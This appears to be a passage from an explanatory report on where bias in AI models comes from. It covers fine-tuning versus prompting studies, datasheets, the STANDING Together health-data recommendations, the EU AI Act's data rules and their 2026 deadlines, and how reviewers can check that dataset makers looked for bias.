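The main tests used models trained to follow instructions. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the Mistral and Falcon models with versions that had only been pretrained, and found correlations of at least 0.98 between their biases, so instruction training had changed the pattern very little.

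As with the fits for CLIP, the correlation can be high even when the amount of bias changes. In the larger Llama model, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain prompt, but the pattern across occupations persisted.

Prompts that asked for fairness had little effect. Two other kinds of prompt worked best for the smaller Llama model. One first replaced the gendered words with neutral ones, which cut average bias from about 27% to 5.7%. The other asserted the opposite stereotype, such as that most drummers are women. But the neutral wording barely weakened the correlation in Mistral and Falcon, and asserting the opposite stereotype left it at 0.87 in Falcon, so a company can't rely on one such prompt for every model.

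### How both findings can be true

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| | Steed and colleagues, Baksi and colleagues | Sivakumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Further training on many labelled examples | A prompt |
| Model's parameters | Change | Stay the same |
| What the researchers did | Altered the pretrained model and looked for a later effect | Compared one model's biases before and after |
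| Measures of bias | Different before and after | The same before and after |
| Kind of model | Small models that fill in missing words | Models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that write text |

Fine-tuning on thousands of biographies gives a model new evidence about who works as a surgeon, which can replace what it learned before. A prompt with a few examples gives it almost no new evidence, so the model relies on its pretraining. The Wikipedia result fits this explanation, since the old association persisted where the new data no longer contained the word.

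The choice of measures also matters. Sivakumar and colleagues gave the same sentences to the same model twice, so a strong correlation is not surprising. They make no claim about causes, but they argue that earlier studies may have missed a real connection by using unrelated tests before and after. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why altering the pretrained model left the later classifiers unchanged.

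A developer who will only write prompts should therefore compare the biases of several models before choosing one, and has good reason to care how their makers selected the pretraining text. A developer with a large labelled dataset should check that dataset first. Someone with a small dataset needs to consider bias from both the model and the dataset. None of these researchers compared adapted models whose pretraining data differed only in its balance, and that test is also missing for CLIP.

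### Tests from 2026

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in four published versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from different stages of its training. The pretrained version had a total bias proportion of 17.8%, more than half of it what the study calls deep bias. Fine-tuning on example answers roughly doubled the total, mainly by adding shallow bias, and later training added more. Deep bias stayed close to its pretrained level throughout. Some of the increase after fine-tuning may come from the question format, because the pretrained version needed a different template.

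On this evidence, pretraining and later training each add bias, so cleaning only one of them would leave a good deal of it. The evidence also counts against the hope that post-training mostly removes bias.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) identifies the connections in older models that contribute most to favouring one's own group over outsiders. After fine-tuning meant to reduce this bias, the smallest version of GPT-2 showed less bias, but 98% of its 300 most important connections were the same as before. In Llama 3, none of the top connections behind favouring one's own group remained, but 84% of those behind the combined bias did. A model can show less bias while keeping most of the connections behind it. The bias might therefore return after further training, but that would need a separate test.

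The same remedy can also work on one model and fail on another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had models answer as people from different countries, then fine-tuned each model on the five personas for which its cultural bias was worst. In Bielik, a model with 11 billion parameters, bias fell for all five personas, by an average of 16.8%. In Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, it rose for four of the five, by 13.9% on average, although with so few personas that increase was not statistically significant.

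## Checking that the design work was done

The same remedy can work on one model and fail on another, so a model's test scores are weak evidence of how carefully its makers prepared the data. To find out whether a team looked for bias while it could still change its dataset, an outsider needs records the team made at the time. An audit of the finished product, such as the one New York City requires for hiring tools, doesn't supply those records.

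### What a datasheet can show

A *datasheet* is a set of written answers that a dataset's makers publish alongside the data. Gebru and colleagues, who proposed the format, ask why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what people should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it.

Many of these answers describe the files. Anyone with a copy can count the images, for example, and the makers can do so just before release. Other answers describe past events, which the files don't show unless somebody recorded them.

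| Possible entry | When makers can still write it truthfully |
|---|---|
| Number of items, file formats, licence | At any time |
| Each group's share, by self-reported attributes | Only if they asked people while they could still reach them |
| What participants agreed to | Only if they explained the project and asked |
| How often annotators disagreed | Only if they kept each annotator's answers |
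| How much each filter removed from each group | Only if they kept the unfiltered data or counted as they went |
| Which other target labels they considered | Only if they considered any |

The standard datasheet questions don't directly cover rejected labels or each filter's effect on each group, so a team can answer them all without mentioning either.

Even a timely entry may not show when the work happened. Suppose two teams' datasheets both report that 18% of patients are Black. One team counted after the first 500 patients, found that 9% were Black, and recruited two more hospitals. The other team counted once, at the end. Only the first team's interim count and its letters to the hospitals would show the difference.

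The evidence on whether such documents change what dataset makers do is discouraging but indirect. Most of the people Zhao and colleagues interviewed about building fair datasets knew little of the published guidance, and one could not recall seeing any. A team that first sees the questions when it is about to release its dataset can't have used them to design the dataset. Documentation also tends to be weakest at giving reasons, as Liu and colleagues found with language benchmarks.

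### The STANDING Together recommendations

Medicine has a more demanding list, STANDING Together, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published in December 2024 in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. Of its 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who make health datasets and 11 are for people who use them to develop or test AI.

More than 350 people from 58 countries took part, although the country count includes people who only looked at a draft on the project's website. The main part of the process was a *Delphi study*, in which participants vote on draft items, see how the drafts change in response to comments, and vote again. The first round had 194 voters and the second had 106. A third round, with 71 voters, dealt with a single late addition. The organisers would have dropped an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted it removed, which never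 happened. The wider group influenced the wording, but 26 people made the final choice of items at a two-day meeting in Birmingham, where they removed three and added one.

Several of the requests to dataset makers concern facts that are hard to reconstruct later:

- what individuals were told would happen to their data
- which groups are missing, and why
- what proportion of each attribute is "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say"
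- who chose the labels, and whether any label is a proxy, such as cost for medical need
- whether measurements are less accurate for some groups, as with pulse oximeters, which overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin

Users of a dataset should decide in advance which groups their tool might fail, then report its performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty. They should also look for groups they had not thought of, and explain any mismatch between the dataset's original purpose and their own. The recommendation to decide in advance comes closest to requiring design-stage work, but it does not require a dated record.

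Under the recommendations, a team that can't meet an item should report this and explain why. This is sensible because no health dataset is complete, but it lets a team follow the recommendations while knowing very little about its data. For example, a collection of scans with no record of ethnicity satisfies the relevant item if its makers disclose the gap. The disclosure helps a hospital choose between datasets, but it doesn't improve the dataset itself.

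There is little evidence that teams are using the recommendations. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, report that the British and Australian regulators of medical devices and the UK's Medical Research Council have acknowledged them, but this doesn't show that anyone built a dataset differently. Laws, who helped write the recommendations, still concludes that adoption needs work, that teams lack tools for applying them, and that full implementation could be expensive for health systems already short of money.

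### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU has turned some of the same requests into law. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text of the AI Act's rules on data for high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, lending and medicine. Developers must manage their training, validation and testing data in ways that cover:

- the relevant design choices
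- how they collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected it
- labelling, cleaning and other preparation
- their assumptions about what the data measures and represents
- whether enough suitable data is available
- possible biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination
- measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
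- gaps in the data, and how to address them

The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and error-free as possible for its purpose. If a system doesn't learn from data, the rules apply only to its test data.

The item on assumptions applies directly to target labels. If a European developer trained a risk score on medical costs, it would have to address the assumption that cost measures need. The developer might still choose cost, but an inspector could challenge that specific assumption. Checking selection rates alone would not meet these requirements.

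However, Article 10 does not set a date by which a developer must examine its data. The Act requires technical documentation before a system goes on the market, which can be long after the developer fixed the dataset. On a plain reading, a company could buy a finished dataset, train a model, and write down its assumptions a month before launch. It would still have to show that the data was suitable, but it could reconstruct its explanation after the fact, as can happen with a datasheet written late.

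The documentation is also mainly for officials. It has to give national authorities and the bodies that certify products enough information to assess compliance. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it through the authorities, but researchers and customers can't use this route.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) started a round of amendments on 19 November 2025. The resulting European Union law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed the practices required by Article 10 without changing the list. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

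| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | New rules on using sensitive data to find and correct bias |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 10, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 10, for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

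For products in the third row, the Commission may also limit Article 10 where the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection.

Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A company that launches a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without meeting Article 10, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A later audit may be the only check available for such systems.

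Slow progress on technical standards was one reason for the delay. A developer that follows an official *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026. It covers quality management, and the others are still in development, so developers don't yet have an official account of what an adequate examination for bias involves.

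### When developers may use sensitive data

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Because this restriction makes it harder for teams to compare groups when they have to, the AI Act makes an exception. The exception was in Article 10(5) until the 2026 amendments deleted that paragraph and put a broader version in a new Article 4a.

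A developer of a high-risk system may use special categories of data as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The developer limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people can see it, and the developer documents their access.
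4. No other party receives it or gains access to it.
5. The developer deletes it after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
6. The developer records why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

Developers of other AI systems, and organisations that use AI systems, may now do the same under the same conditions, but Article 4a doesn't require them to look for bias. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked for such use to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clear scope and strong safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity test.

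The exception is already in force, well before the duty to examine data for bias takes effect, so that developers can prepare. A team now has a legal basis for recording ethnicity when it designs a dataset, if it can justify the need.

The fourth and fifth conditions protect people's privacy but make the work harder to verify. Taken literally, they would stop a developer from giving an independent auditor the ethnicity data it used, and the data might be gone before an auditor arrived. The developer's written justification would remain, but it shows only that the developer had a reason to look for bias, not what it found. A careful developer would therefore keep the results, such as error rates for each group, after deleting the personal records behind them.

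### Public summaries of training data

Separate rules require makers of large generative models to publish summaries of their training data. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, including the sources of the data, how the company cleaned or filtered it, and whether it contains personal or synthetic data. The EU requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

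Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these summaries reveal little about the content and nothing about the reasons for it. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which would fit most large language models. Companies have reasons to stay vague, since copyright holders are suing AI developers over training data. xAI has challenged the Californian law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court ruled against xAI in March, and the company is appealing.

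Orr's deeper objection is that more detail of the same kind would not help much. Several AI companies run their own *crawlers*, programs that collect web pages, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find pages or which pages they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. The entry in a list of sources would be "web pages" however the crawler worked. Orr adds that documentation usually turns a messy, improvised process into a neat story afterwards, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

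This criticism is persuasive about the current summaries, but it undervalues numbers. Researchers learned whose writing C4's blocklist removed by comparing the corpus before and after that filter, without needing to know why Google had used it. A stated reason, like any other part of the documentation, can be a rationalization written afterwards. For checking bias, the most useful addition to a public summary would be the share of text that each filter removed, by language and dialect. A company could publish that without revealing individual documents.

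### The ETSI metrics

A standard set of measurements would make such figures easier to compare. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes a technical report from ETSI, a European standards organisation, that defines 18 measures of data quality, with a formula for each. The measures cover basic quality, usability, fairness and privacy, and the group behind the report has released a free tool that calculates them.

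ETSI's researchers tried the measures on a well-known set of American census records. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women had the label "high earner". They treat this ratio of nearly three to one as a warning sign of bias. In the terms used for image datasets, this disparity is an association bias of 0.20.

The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't identify a fault, since an accurate survey of any population in which men earn much more than women would trigger it. The label may be fine for an economist describing incomes, but the same figures give a lender deciding who deserves credit a reason to look for another label. The score is the same for both uses, so a team has to interpret it in light of the dataset's purpose.

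The test also showed that two of the aims conflict. Age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals, which counts as a privacy failure, but a team needs race and sex to compare groups.

Anyone can run the tool on a finished dataset, so a good score doesn't show when the makers first checked for bias. Dated scores from the months of collection would be much better evidence, particularly if the team changed its recruitment after a bad score.

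### Why teams skip the work

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Of those surveyed, 65% said their teams had some control over data collection and selection, and 58% of that group, or about 38% of all respondents, said they considered fairness at that point. The figures are seven years old, and the industry has changed greatly since. They probably overstated the practice even then, because the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and may have attracted people who cared about fairness. "Considering" fairness could also mean anything from a conversation to a full investigation.

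Lack of interest was part of the problem, since 36% of respondents said their teams did not prioritise fairness at all. But many people who wanted to act did not know how. One team that built software to grade essays needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in its data. It could not tell which schools to collect them from without paying to score every essay. Another team received complaints that its image-captioning program misidentified celebrities from some countries. A developer said nobody on the team knew what the missing Taiwanese celebrities looked like, so they could not choose the right photographs to add.

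The interviews by Zhao and colleagues, from late 2023 and early 2024, are more recent and deal only with datasets. The interviewees had all done this work, so they describe what made it difficult but not why others never started.

Money affected every stage. One interviewee could not find enough medical experts to label X-rays and similar images, even at $75 to $100 an hour. Funders were reluctant to pay for careful collection and even more reluctant to pay for maintenance. Machine learning researchers also gain more academic credit for models than for data, which added to the problem. An interviewee described business clients who asked why they should care about the last 1% of customers if the product worked for the other 99%.

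Other obstacles make the work harder to check. Some data vendors would not reveal who their annotators were or how much they were paid, and in some countries it may be illegal to ask annotators about parts of their personal lives. A dataset's makers may then be unable to say whose judgement their labels reflect, even if they are willing to. French privacy law also prevented one interviewee's team from releasing a clinical dataset. Other interviewees stored only links to images to avoid copyright trouble, so parts of their datasets disappeared as the links broke.

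Sony funded the study. Most interviewees were from North America and Europe, so it may miss obstacles that matter more elsewhere. Still, its findings suggest that a template alone will not persuade many teams to do the work. A requirement from a funder, journal or customer would at least give them a reason to budget for it.

### Questions for a dataset's makers

A reviewer should give most weight to records that someone outside the team also holds, such as a publicly filed plan, an ethics board's approval, or instructions sent to a vendor, because the team could not easily rewrite them. These records prove that the team looked for bias, but the reviewer still has to judge whether it looked well. A file that records no problems should raise doubts, since even FHIBE's careful team found a skew in the pictures its vendors sent.

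| Question | Document that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What did you want to measure, and which other labels did you compare? | Dated notes or pilot results from before the main collection |
| Which groups did you plan to compare, and how many items did you want from each? | The filed plan or purpose statement |
| Who supplied each sensitive attribute, and what had people agreed to? | The questionnaire and consent form |
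| Which groups did you fail to recruit? | Recruitment totals set against the targets |
| Who labelled the data, and where did they disagree? | The vendor contract and each annotator's answers |
| How much did each filter remove from each group? | Counts from before and after each filter |
| What did you change because of a check for bias? | Successive versions of the instructions to recruiters, annotators or vendors |
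| In the EU, why did you need special categories of data, and when did you delete them? | The record of processing and the deletion log |
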